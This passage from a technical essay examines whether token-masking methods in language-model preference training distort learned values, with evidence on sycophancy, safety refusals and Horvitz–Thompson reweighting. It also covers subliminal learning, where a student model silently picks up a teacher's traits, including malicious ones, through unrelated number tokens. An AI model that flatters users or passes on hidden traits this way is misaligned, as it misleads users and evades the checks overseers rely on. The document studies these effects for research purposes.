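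Selecting tokens by a rule gives results that range from good to very poor. Training on the first fifth of each response taught the model almost nothing. Training on the last fifth worked better, but still much worse than training on all tokens. Training only on the tokens with the smallest loss terms, or only on those where the model was most certain of the next word, left accuracy close to zero.

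For the main comparison, on attention entropy, Li and colleagues trained on the full dataset and tested on four sets of problems. AIME, an American competition for strong school students, was by far the hardest for these models, and MATH was the easiest.

| Tokens that contribute | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 |
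| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 |
| Lowest attention entropy | 5.60 | 30.47 | 24.39 | 66.43 | 31.72 |
| Highest attention entropy, all runs | 4.62 | 20.18 | 16.82 | 46.79 | 22.10 |
| Highest attention entropy, three surviving runs | 12.31 | 37.18 | 22.73 | 70.98 | 35.80 |
| Highest predictive entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 |

When models trained on tokens with low attention entropy, progress levelled off early. When they trained on tokens with high attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed, on average after about 22 steps, and the models ended up writing very short or disordered answers. The other three runs did better on AIME than full-token training. Picking out successful runs afterwards makes a method look better than it is, and Li and colleagues use these three only as a sign that tokens with high attention entropy contain something useful.

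### The same average with a different mix

The last row of the table matters most for the question of values. Its mask selects tokens by predictive entropy, as Wang and colleagues do, and differs only in ranking them within each response instead of across the batch. Its average is 34.35, against 34.39 for all tokens. From the average alone, one would conclude that the other 80% of tokens made no difference.

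The separate scores did change, but the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. Accuracy on MATH rose from 71.80% to 74.41%, while accuracy on AIME fell from 5.83% to 1.84%, less than a third of its former level. The Minerva score rose by 1.8 points, and the OlympiadBench score fell by 0.6.

Some of these differences may be noise. The two large changes, the gain on MATH and the loss of 4.0 points on AIME, are two to four times the spread that Li and colleagues report between repeated runs. But the random mask, which has no systematic preference for any kind of token, also raised AIME by 2.3 points and lowered Minerva by 2.8, so changes of that size can evidently occur without biased selection. The gain on MATH is no larger and may not be a real effect of the rule. The loss on AIME is harder to dismiss as noise, although at such low accuracies it depends on a small number of correct answers.

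Li and colleagues then gave the tokens sliding weights instead of a sharp cut-off. One schedule put more weight on tokens with low attention entropy early in training and on those with high attention entropy later. The other did the reverse. Their average scores were 37.15 and 36.85 respectively, both better than full-token training. On AIME, the first schedule scored 9.75% and the second 3.78%, but the second did better on the three other sets. Both schedules used the same range of weights over the whole of training and differed only in the order.

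These are skills, not values, and all the models in this study are Qwen models. But the bias formula applies to both skills and values, and biases with opposite signs can cancel in the total.

### Is full-token training the right target?

So far, we have judged a mask by comparing its update with the full-token update. But differing from that update is a flaw only if full-token training is what we want.

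In the HH-RLHF experiment, every full-token method made the 13-billion-parameter model worse, so an unbiased estimate of the full-token update would have accurately estimated a harmful change. Raters also judged whole responses rather than individual tokens. Training gives every token the same coefficient for convenience, not because people endorsed that weighting.

Saini and colleagues take this position explicitly, writing that ADPO's mask "deliberately changes the objective". They don't claim to estimate the DPO gradient without bias. They think the gradient's effects on common words are mostly interference. On this view, correcting for the missing tokens, as a survey statistician would, is the wrong goal because it would also restore the interference.

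Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, study a researcher who has many unlabelled examples but can afford to label only some. The researcher chooses which to label with the help of a surrogate model that can guess the labels better than chance. The researcher can then train on the chosen examples without weights, or weight each one by one divided by its inclusion probability so that the weighted sum is right on average.

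Unweighted training can be much better. In one of their examples, the task is to find the slope of a straight line through zero from noisy points, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose that the budget covers 30% of the points and that we set the expected squared error with all points to 1. Their formulas then give:

| Selection | Error relative to all points |
| --- | --- |
| Random 30% | 3.3 |
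| Best possible selection with weights | 2.5 |
| The 30% farthest from zero, without weights | 1.5 |

Points far from zero give the most information about the slope. The weighted method selects them more often but gives each one less weight, which loses much of the advantage. Kolossov and colleagues prove that for other distributions of points, the unweighted method can outperform the weighted one by an arbitrarily large factor.

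In this example, using all the points is still best. But a selection can also beat the full data, as a simple average shows. Suppose we measure a temperature with 100 thermometers, of which 90 have an error variance of 1 and ten bad ones have a variance of 25. The average of all 100 readings has a variance of 0.034. If we drop the ten bad thermometers, the variance falls to 0.011. Dropping a reading helps whenever its variance is more than twice the average variance. Kolossov and colleagues derive a general form of this condition and construct cases in linear and logistic regression where it holds. In an experiment with about 34,000 images, some selected subsets gave a lower test error than the full set, even with a surrogate trained on only 1,472 examples.

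Training on the full data gives a worse model in such cases because ordinary training gives good and bad examples equal weight. With the best possible weights, more data would never hurt. When a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, correctly describes how the labels arise, selection without weights can't give a better model than training on the full data.

### What the theory requires of a mask

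Two conditions limit how far this theory applies to tokens. First, the selection may use the inputs and the surrogate's predictions, but not the labels. Second, given enough data, training on the selected examples must lead to the same best parameters as training on all of them. If the second condition fails, the error generally doesn't shrink to zero, however much data there is.

In ordinary next-token training, the label is the next token, so selecting by entropy meets the first condition, but selecting by the token's own probability does not. In preference training, the label is the rater's choice. SePO uses this label to select tokens. ConfPO and ADPO do not, but they remove terms from inside each pair's margin, while the theory is about choosing whole examples. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for any of these three methods.

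The second condition matters more for values. In the thermometer example, every instrument measures the same temperature, so dropping some of them doesn't change the value their average approaches. But some tokens may push the model towards caution and others away from it, so dropping one kind would change how cautious the model ends up. Before using the theory to defend a mask, we would have to show that the mask doesn't cause such a change, which is the point in dispute.

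### Why a higher score doesn't settle it

The objection is right that departing from full-token training isn't necessarily an error. If people would endorse a different update, the full-token update is itself biased, and a mask might reduce that bias. The gains from ADPO and sliding weights suggest that this can happen for the qualities benchmarks measure.

But a better average doesn't show that the mix of values stayed the same or changed in a way people would accept. Suppose a judge's score is weighted 90% on helpfulness and 10% on caution. If a mask raises helpfulness by 5 points and lowers caution by 20, the overall score rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points, which is about the size of ADPO's gain on AlpacaEval. A model that improved by 2.5 points on both would have the same overall gain.

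Comparison with full-token training is still useful when the target is different. It shows how the mask changed each value, though not whether the change was good. That information is as useful to someone who drops tokens on purpose, as Saini and colleagues do, as to someone who drops them to save computation. A judge's overall preference and accuracy on maths problems don't provide it, because neither gives a separate score for caution, honesty or deference.

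## Which values sit in the tokens that get dropped?

Whether a mask weakens a value depends on which words express that value and how the scoring model ranks them. Yang et al., Yoon et al. and Saini et al. didn't test their models on individual values, so most of the evidence comes from other studies.

The most direct evidence comes from a study of sycophancy, where keeping only improbable tokens removed much of the benefit of training. In safety experiments, by contrast, giving more weight to high-scoring tokens made models much safer.

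### A direct test on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Chinese-language models that play the therapist in dialogues with autistic children. If a child says that apples are blue, the therapist should repeat or simplify the question. Praising the answer, or following the child to a new topic, could reinforce the mistake.

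They built 912 training pairs in which one response is sycophantic and the other is an edited version that isn't, with as few changes as possible. They then trained three models on these pairs with several methods and tested them on 182 other dialogues. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy:

| Starting model | Before preference training | SimPO (all tokens) | ConfPO (improbable tokens) | Share of SimPO's gain that ConfPO achieved |
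| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-Chinese 8B | 61.0 | 83.0 | 73.1 | 55% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 63.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 | 77.5 | 70.3 | 63% |

ConfPO is SimPO with a mask, so this comparison nearly isolates the effect of dropping tokens. On AlpacaEval, ConfPO had beaten SimPO on all four models that Yoon and colleagues tried. Here it did worse on all three models, and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4 and a human expert, agreed on every model. With 182 dialogues, each gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the 7-point gap for Qwen could be chance. The gaps of 10 and 12 points are harder to explain by chance, but differences in tuning may account for part of them, since ConfPO often needs different settings from SimPO.

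To find the cause, Lai and colleagues counted tokens as sycophantic if they appeared in the rejected response but not in the edited one. The model gave these tokens an average probability of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the tokens that both responses share. Low probability is therefore some guide to sycophancy, but a weak one, because the tokens ConfPO keeps match the sycophantic tokens only slightly better than a random selection of the same size does. Their F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.63 and 0.59.

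A tenth of the sycophantic tokens had a probability above 0.93, and ConfPO would almost always drop these. This may be a general weakness of keeping only improbable tokens. If a model already tends to say "That's right!", those words are probable, so the rule will often drop the tokens that express habits training is supposed to change.

Dropping tokens isn't harmful in itself. Lai and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with a version of DPO that dropped every token the two responses shared. The model scored 87.9%, against 86.8% with ordinary DPO, a difference of two dialogues. The rule kept the right tokens because the pairs were built to differ only where it mattered. In ordinary preference data, the two responses often differ almost everywhere, so the same rule would drop far fewer tokens and be a poorer guide to what raters cared about.

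The result also didn't appear on a second sycophancy test, which checks whether a model accepts correct suggestions from a user and rejects incorrect ones. ConfPO scored 71.2% on that test and SimPO scored 68.9%, so the evidence that ConfPO weakens training against sycophancy comes from one small and unusual dataset.

In the same study, GPT-4o marked the shortest sycophantic passages in 503 responses, which gives a rough measure of how concentrated a value can be. The passages made up 43% of the characters on average (median 40%). Lai and colleagues describe this as localised, but it is more than the 30% of tokens that SePO keeps. If shares of characters and tokens are similar, even a perfect ranking that kept 30% of tokens would drop part of the sycophantic passage in more than half of these responses. The responses were only about a sentence long, though, and the share is probably smaller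 in longer texts.

### When the high scores fall on safety words

Selection may also strengthen a value if the words that express it score highly. The best evidence for this comes from TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by comparing two contrasting models.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety, and then gave it harmful requests. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard, judged the responses, and a separate reward model scored helpfulness on ordinary requests:

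| Source of the token weights | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 74.4% | 7.9 |
| TIS-DPO with equal weights | 74.9% | 7.8 |
| One model with two contrasting instructions | 75.9% | 8.0 |
| Two models fine-tuned on chosen or rejected responses | 89.6% | 7.8 |
| Two models trained with DPO, one on swapped labels | 96.7% | 8.0 |
| Random weights | 21% | 6.5 |

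With equal weights, TIS-DPO did no better than DPO, so the improvement comes from the weights and not from other changes to the loss. The best weights raised the share of safe responses by 22 points without lowering helpfulness. In an example about using stolen customer data, safety-related words in the preferred response and words promoting dangerous actions in the rejected one had higher weights.

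The weights from contrasting instructions hardly helped, although they use the same formula. Liu and colleagues think this is because the responses in the dataset differ from what the model would write, which makes the scores less accurate. When the responses came from the model, these weights raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% to 68.3%.

Random weights probably did badly because some of them were negative, rather than because the selection was careless. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. If so, about a quarter were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction. Dropping tokens at random never does this, and in Yoon and colleagues' experiments it lowered performance by only three or four points.

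These experiments show that a good scoring model can strengthen a value when its training data are about that value. Because the dataset, the scoring models and the test all concerned safety, the experiments don't show what happens to other values. A model could become safer while becoming less honest or more deferential. TIS-DPO never drops a token completely, so a mask that does might not have the same effect.

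*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example for medical caution, in which a user with a headache asks what to do. The method gives high importance to "medical attention" and "promptly" in the preferred response, and penalises "painkillers" and "casually" in the other. This single case shows which words the method weighted, but not whether the model became more cautious.

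### The scoring model's own biases

A scoring model can also rank words too high or too low for reasons that have little to do with what people value. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which score whole responses, so we can only infer that it applies to token selection.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten public reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The models differed widely, even when the same developer had trained them. They overvalued common words and gave low scores to terms for identity groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people".

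Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may have caused the low scores for identity groups. If such terms appear mostly in hateful examples, a model can learn to give the terms themselves low scores. In SePO, an oracle with this bias would tend to drop a group's name from chosen responses and keep it in rejected ones, in both cases because its score is low. Training would then make the model less likely to mention the group at all, even respectfully. Nobody has checked whether SePO's oracles have this bias.

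The reward models also distinguished more clearly among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. In one small model, "pathologist" scored −9.25 and "killers" −9.31. If SePO's oracle is similarly imprecise at the lower end, it will select tokens less reliably from rejected responses than from chosen ones.

Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it was trained from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used standard word lists from psychology to compare reward models based on Llama and Gemma. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom ("agency") higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships ("communion") higher. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no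 agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To rule out differences in the preference data, they trained reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In a series of runs with more data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, more than the 61,135 that Yang and colleagues used to train SePO's oracles.

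SePO may have less of this problem than a reward model, because its score subtracts the log-probability that the reference model gave the token before preference training. If that model already favoured "freedom", much of the preference cancels out. The cancellation fails when the two models come from different families. Christian and colleagues scored tokens by the log-ratio between Llama and Gemma models, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to write. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models. A selection rule that compared models from two families could therefore select tokens partly for the difference between the families' values.

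Formatting can displace values among the kept tokens. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists surface features that reward models are known or suspected to favour, including length, exclamation marks and bold text. If an oracle also favoured bold text, ten bold markers in a 100-token response could make up a third of the 30 tokens SePO keeps, leaving fewer for words that express caution or honesty.

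### Values that raters dispute or rarely meet

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many raters. In the standard model of such choices, which DPO also uses, if a share $p$ of raters prefer one response to another, the difference between the two rewards is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose two responses differ only in a cautious phrase. Six in ten raters like caution and choose the cautious response 90% of the time, while the rest dislike caution and choose that response only 10% of the time. The difference in reward between the two responses would be 2.2 for either group alone, but in opposite directions. In the pooled data, the cautious response wins 58% of the time, and the difference is only 0.3. An oracle fitted to these data would give the phrase a low score, close to what it would get if all the raters were indifferent to caution.

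However, dropping the phrase may not change the outcome much. In 100 such pairs, full-token training would push the phrase up 58 times and down 42 times. Most of these pushes would cancel, leaving a net 16 upward pushes for the mask to remove, so disagreement among raters weakens the value far more than the mask does.

The mask matters more for values that are rare but undisputed. Suppose a warning about mixing two medicines appears in five of 60,000 pairs, always in the chosen response. Full-token training pushes it up all five times. But five examples may barely move the oracle's log-ratios from their starting value of zero. If the warning then ranks below the top 30% each time, the mask removes all its direct training. The oracle may still score it highly if it has learned from similar warnings, which is more likely for common kinds of caution than for unusual ones.

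These examples follow from the arithmetic, but no experiment has tested them on a real oracle. To test them, researchers would need data in which they know how much the raters disagreed and how often each value appears.

### Common words, openings and endings

ADPO drops the most common vocabulary entries, so we can see exactly which words lose their direct training. Saini and colleagues print two lists for the same threshold. Both contain "can", and the longer one, from an analysis of token frequencies, also contains "I", "you", "your" and the end-of-response marker.

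The effect on hedging is probably limited. Neither list includes "may", "might", "should", "probably" or "not", so the preference loss still trains them directly. For Llama 3 and Qwen, the entry for "I" covers only the token with a space before it. ADPO therefore keeps the "I" that opens a response such as "I'm not sure", which is a different token, and drops "I" only later in the text, as in "so I would ask a doctor".

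By our estimate, the common words carry about 10% of the preference signal for Llama 3 and Qwen, and 15% for Mistral. We used measurements from Saini and colleagues, who recorded which words were associated with chosen or rejected responses in one set of pairs and measured how well those associations held in another. For Llama 3, the signal per token was 0.00032 for the common words, which make up 36% of tokens, and 0.00160 for the rest. This measure ignores context, so it can't detect a word that raters like in one sentence and dislike in another. It also doesn't show which values the signal concerns.

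Whether ADPO drops the end-of-response marker depends on how long the responses are. In the frequency analysis with Qwen's tokenizer, responses averaged about 397 tokens. The marker occurs once per response, so it made up about 0.25% of tokens, just over the 0.2% threshold above which ADPO drops a token. If responses had averaged more than 500 tokens, ADPO would have kept the marker. The dataset's average response length, which has nothing to do with preferences, can therefore determine whether the preference loss directly trains a model on when to stop.

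Dropping the end-of-response marker could make answers longer or shorter. DPO raises the marker's probability at the end of the chosen response and lowers it at the end of the rejected one. If raters prefer longer answers, the model learns not to stop where the shorter answer stopped. Dropping the marker removes this pressure towards longer answers, but also removes the pressure to stop after a good answer.

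Lai and colleagues measured the probability of the end-of-answer marker at the point where a reference answer ended. Ordinary DPO, which trains on every token, lowered that probability substantially. The Qwen model's answers grew from an average of 9.5 tokens to 17.8 and became much more repetitive. Answers averaged 9.3 tokens with the version of DPO that dropped shared tokens and 10.1 with ConfPO. In this case, ordinary DPO caused the problem and the masked methods avoided it. But SimPO also trains on every token, and its answers averaged only 7.9 tokens, so the form of the loss matters as well.

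Yang and colleagues suggest that dropping some of these markers explains SePO's good length-controlled scores, but they don't test this. The question also matters for values because caveats often come at the end of an answer, so a model that learns to stop earlier may leave them out.

The opening of a response may matter even more for safety. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that current safety training is "shallow" and leaves models vulnerable to attack, as Christian and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Shallow here means that the training mainly changes the first few tokens. Once a model has begun to refuse, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict.

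If so, the choice of mask could have a large effect on refusals. Selective Token Masking, which drops improbable tokens during supervised fine-tuning, would be a poor choice for teaching them. A model that usually complies gives the first words of a refusal a low probability, so the rule would drop those words and keep the predictable remainder. The model would learn how to continue a refusal but get no direct training in starting one. ConfPO and SePO would be more likely to keep the opening, ConfPO because it is improbable and SePO because the log-ratio is often high for the first word that makes a good answer likely. These predictions follow from the rules, and no published experiment on these methods has tested them on refusals.

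In mathematics, the opening seems to matter much less. Li and colleagues found that training on the first fifth of each response taught a model almost nothing about solving problems. A mask that works well for mathematics may therefore be a bad choice for safety training.

### Traits in tokens that seem unrelated

Research on subliminal learning shows that a value isn't always expressed in words with a related meaning, as we have assumed it is so far. In these experiments, a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then writes sequences of numbers. A student model that started from the same base model trains on the numbers alone. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "owl" more often than before training.

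*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two explanations of how subliminal learning works. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. When they masked these tokens, most of the transfer disappeared. Zur and colleagues found that some tokens are linked inside a model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Giving a model the number "087" could also make it favour owls.

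The masking experiment is direct evidence that dropping a few tokens can determine whether a model acquires a preference. Reading through the dropped tokens may not reveal what was lost, since "087" has no apparent connection to owls. It is an open question whether the usual selection rules keep divergence tokens. There is no obvious reason for an oracle trained on chat preferences to give a number like "087" a high score, so SePO might well drop it, which would be an advantage if the hidden trait were harmful.

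A liking for owls is very different from honesty or caution, and the student often learns less than its answers suggest. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. They had mostly learned the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. With the colour crimson, students did learn the attitude. They named crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

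The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Amjith and colleagues used LoRA, and the title of another paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to LoRA.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how a teacher's trait builds up in a student model. They scored each training example by how much more likely the teacher's instruction made it. A single example's score only weakly predicted how far one training step on it would move the student towards the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85.

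Averaging over many examples removes noise, so some increase is expected. Still, the result shows that a trait can come from contributions that are too weak to identify individually. The scores were for whole examples, but the same may be true of tokens. If so, a scoring model that selects tokens for their individual importance could miss a value that depends on thousands of small contributions.

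Developers can also leave data out deliberately to shape a model. Christian and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering the pretraining data reduced the risk from adversarial attacks. That filtering removed data based on its content, whereas a token mask removes whatever scores low.

Liu, Dong and colleagues controlled a trait without dropping any tokens. They added a penalty to the loss when the student moves too far along the trait's direction. The penalty reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% in students of a malicious teacher, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. It needs a measurement of the trait before training starts, so it can only protect against changes that someone has thought to look for.

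## What would inverse-probability weighting recommend?

Survey statisticians correct for unequal inclusion probabilities by weighting each sampled person by one divided by that person's probability of inclusion. The same correction works for tokens only if every token has some chance of being kept. Most token masks give the dropped tokens no chance, so weighting can't correct for their absence. A survey statistician would advise changing the mask before training starts to give every token some chance.

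### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this correction in 1952. In the school poll at the bus stop, bus riders had a 0.2 probability of being included and walkers had a 0.05 probability, so each bus rider in the sample counts as 5 pupils and each walker as 20. On average, the weighted sample then represents 400 bus riders and 600 walkers, which matches the school's actual numbers.

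As before, $M_t$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, and $z_t$ is the token's push on some value. If $p_t$ is its inclusion probability, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average push is

$$\hat z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{M_t}{p_t}\, z_t.$$

Its average over all possible draws of the mask is

$$\begin{aligned}
E[\hat z] &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{E[M_t]}{p_t}\, z_t \\
&= \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{p_t}{p_t}\, z_t \\
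&= \bar z.
\end{aligned}$$

The proof treats $z_t$ and $p_t$ as fixed and only the mask as random. It doesn't require the draws for different tokens to be independent. It also works if we replace $z_t$ with the token's whole gradient, so the same weights remove the bias for every value, including those nobody measured.

The probabilities may depend on anything known before the draw, such as the score, the preference label or the token itself. Suppose the biased oracle from the earlier example keeps "certainly" with probability 0.6 in chosen responses and 0.05 in rejected ones. The weights are 1.67 and 20. After weighting, the expected 60 pushes up and 5 pushes down each count as 100, so they cancel.

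### Why weights can't repair a fixed mask

Under SePO, or any other rule that always keeps the top-scoring tokens, a kept token has $p = 1$, so its weight is 1, and a dropped token has $p = 0$ and never enters the sum. Applying the Horvitz–Thompson formula therefore leaves the update unchanged.

Other weights don't help either. In the example with three values, unequal weights on the kept tokens could correct the wrong sign of the push on C, but we can't determine from those tokens which weights would give the right answer.

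The remedy is to replace the cut-off with random sampling that gives every token a positive probability of selection, and to record those probabilities. The training program should also draw a new mask at every step. If it reuses one mask on every pass through the data, the random error is the same each time and doesn't average out.

### Random masks in reinforcement learning

Sang and colleagues tested such lotteries with GRPO on maths problems. They always computed the reward from the complete response, and the methods differed only in which tokens contributed to the update:

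- Full training used every token.
- Random masking kept each token with probability 0.5 and gave it a weight of 2.
- Random prefix cutting kept the response up to a randomly chosen point, at least 100 tokens in, and dropped the rest.
- Fixed truncation always kept the first half of the response, without weights.

Under random prefix cutting, the first 100 tokens always count. In a response of $T$ tokens, a later token has the inclusion probability

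$$p_t = \frac{T - t + 1}{T - 99}.$$

In a response of 1,000 tokens, the 550th token has a probability of about 0.5 of contributing, so its weight is about 2. The 900th has a weight of 8.9. The last token contributes only if the random point falls at the very end, which has a probability of 1 in 901, so its weight is 901.

They trained each method five times on each of two models. These are the average results for Qwen3-8B, with the time for the forward and backward passes of one training step:

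| Method | MATH accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Time per step | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full training | 0.768 | 0.257 | 0.202 | 312 s | 47.7 GB |
| Random masking | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.207 | 312 s | 47.8 GB |
| Random prefix cutting | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.201 | 220 s | 39.2 GB |
| Fixed truncation | 0.633 | 0.190 | 0.159 | 183 s | 33.8 GB |

Random prefix cutting and fixed truncation process a similar number of tokens, but on MATH, random prefix cutting nearly matched full training, while fixed truncation lost 13.5 percentage points. The difference is clear, since the 95% confidence intervals are at most one point either way. Fixed truncation mostly made the model less reliable. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.2% of MATH problems at least once, compared with 91.1% after full training.

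The results for the other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are noisier. On MATH, full training and random masking both scored 0.61, random prefix cutting scored 0.67, and fixed truncation scored 0.36, with an interval of ±0.27. On AIME 2024, full training scored 0.259, random masking 0.190, and random prefix cutting 0.170. Sang and colleagues consider the weighted methods on par with full training because the confidence intervals overlap, but that is a lenient test. Both weighted methods scored below full training on AIME 2024 with both models, so they may perform slightly worse on hard problems.

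The experiment is better evidence for random selection than for weights. In random masking, every kept token has the same weight, so the weights can't change the balance between tokens. Only random prefix cutting uses unequal weights, and the experiment didn't include a run with random prefixes but without weights. So we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the weights and how much from giving late tokens some chance of contributing.

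Random masking also saved no time or memory on Qwen3-8B, since the forward pass still covers every token.

### The cost of a small probability

Weights remove bias but add variance. If a token's gradient is $g$, the expected squared length of its weighted contribution is

$$E\left[\left\lVert \frac{M}{p}\, g \right\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{p^2}\cdot p\,\lVert g \rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{p}.$$

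Inverse-probability weighting divides each selected token's contribution to the gradient by $p$, the probability that the token was selected. A $p$ of 0.5 doubles the contribution, and a $p$ of 0.1 makes it ten times as large. Sang and colleagues point out that this can trigger gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. They could lower $p$ until clipping became dominant, but training was unstable beyond that point.

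Clipping also undermines the proof, because it mainly shrinks steps in which a few tokens have large weights. AdamW has a similar effect, because it moves parameters with noisier gradients less. An unbiased gradient therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased change to the model, and the bias grows as the weights become more extreme.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Neither of the two random sampling schemes uses token scores. Sang and colleagues leave score-based probabilities to future work, so their results don't show how a weighted version of SePO or ConfPO would perform.

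The simplest design keeps the high-scoring tokens as before and adds a floor, a minimum probability for all the others. Suppose that we always keep the top 30 tokens of a 100-token response and keep each of the other 70 with probability 0.1 and weight 10. On average, this adds seven tokens to the update. For value C, the top 30 tokens have a mean push of −0.1 and the rest have a mean of 0.2, so the estimate is on average

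$$0.3 \times (-0.1) + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.2 = 0.11,$$

which is the full-token average. The variance comes only from the 70 tokens in the lottery. If the draws are independent, it is

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{\text{lottery}} \frac{1-p}{p}\, z_t^2.$$

Suppose the pushes of these tokens have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average square is then $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$, and the variance is $70 \times 9 \times 0.29 / 100^2 = 0.018$. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.14.

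For a single response, that is larger than the push we want to estimate, so the estimate will often have the wrong sign. Averaging over a training batch of 128 similar responses reduces the standard error to 0.012, about a ninth of the push. A larger batch wouldn't correct the fixed mask's estimate of −0.1.

Lowering the floor to $p = 0.01$, with a weight of 100, would reduce the update by only about six tokens per response but make the standard error more than three times as large.

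Is it best to keep the top tokens with certainty? In an appendix, Sang and colleagues derive the probabilities that minimise the variance for a fixed expected number of tokens. If we ignore correlations between tokens, the task is to minimise $\sum_t z_t^2/p_t$ while $\sum_t p_t$ stays the same. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one token to another can't help, so $z_t^2/p_t^2$ must be equal for all tokens. The best probability is therefore proportional to the size of the contribution:

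$$p_t \propto |z_t|.$$

Random prefix cutting can't use this result because it sets the cut before the forward pass, when the sizes of the terms are still unknown. A mask that drops tokens at scattered positions could use it, because its forward pass covers the whole response anyway.

We can apply the idea to value C by giving one probability to the top 30 tokens and another to the rest. As in the earlier calculation of the data defect correlation, let the standard deviation across all 100 tokens be 1. All three designs below are unbiased and use 37 tokens on average:

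| Design | Probability for the top 30 | Probability for the other 70 | Standard error, one response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chances | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Best two probabilities | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The floor design gives a slightly less precise estimate than ignoring the scores, because it makes the top tokens ten times as likely to be kept as the others when their pushes are only about three times as large. Using the scores improves the estimate only if the probabilities of keeping tokens differ by about as much as their pushes do.

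The best selection probabilities also differ from one value to another. A token with a large effect on honesty may have almost none on caution, so no single set of probabilities gives the most precise estimate for both. A score based on the overall size of a token's gradient, which is close to what ConfPO measures, would be a reasonable compromise.

### A test with diffusion language models

The nearest experiment with score-based probabilities was on diffusion language models. These models start with every token hidden and fill the tokens in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Supervised training hides each token of an example with probability $t$, and the model learns to restore the hidden ones. Only hidden tokens contribute to the loss, each with a weight of $1/t$, which is the Horvitz–Thompson weight.

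In *GIFT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the probability of hiding a token depend on entropy. They hid the whole response, measured how uncertain the model was at each position, and gave uncertain tokens a higher probability $t_i$ of being hidden. The weight became $1/t_i$. This raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.2 points over standard training in all four of their main comparisons.

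They also tried keeping the hiding probability equal across tokens and multiplying the loss by the entropy score. That gave an average of 34.2, below both standard training (34.9) and GIFT (35.8). When they replaced entropy with the improbability of the actual next token, the average fell to 31.0, lower than before training.

The experiment shows that training can remain stable with unequal, score-based probabilities and inverse weights, although Xu and colleagues had to take the square root of the entropy because the raw values could make training unstable. The gains don't show that weighted sampling is better for ordinary models. In an ordinary model with exact Horvitz–Thompson weights, changing the probabilities should change only the noise in the update, not its average. In a diffusion model, it also changes the task, because a hidden token is no longer available as context for the others.

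### Following up the people who didn't answer

The floor design resembles a method that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1946 for postal surveys. Posting a questionnaire is cheap, but many people don't reply. Visiting everyone who didn't reply would be too expensive, so they proposed visiting a random sample of them. If 400 of 1,000 people reply and interviewers visit 150 of the other 600, the estimate is

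$$0.4 \times \text{mean of the replies} + 0.6 \times \text{mean of the interviews}.$$

Each interviewed person has a weight of 4. The method needs no assumption about why people didn't reply, as long as the interviewers get an answer from everyone they visit. This is hard to do with people but easy with tokens, because every sampled token can be used.

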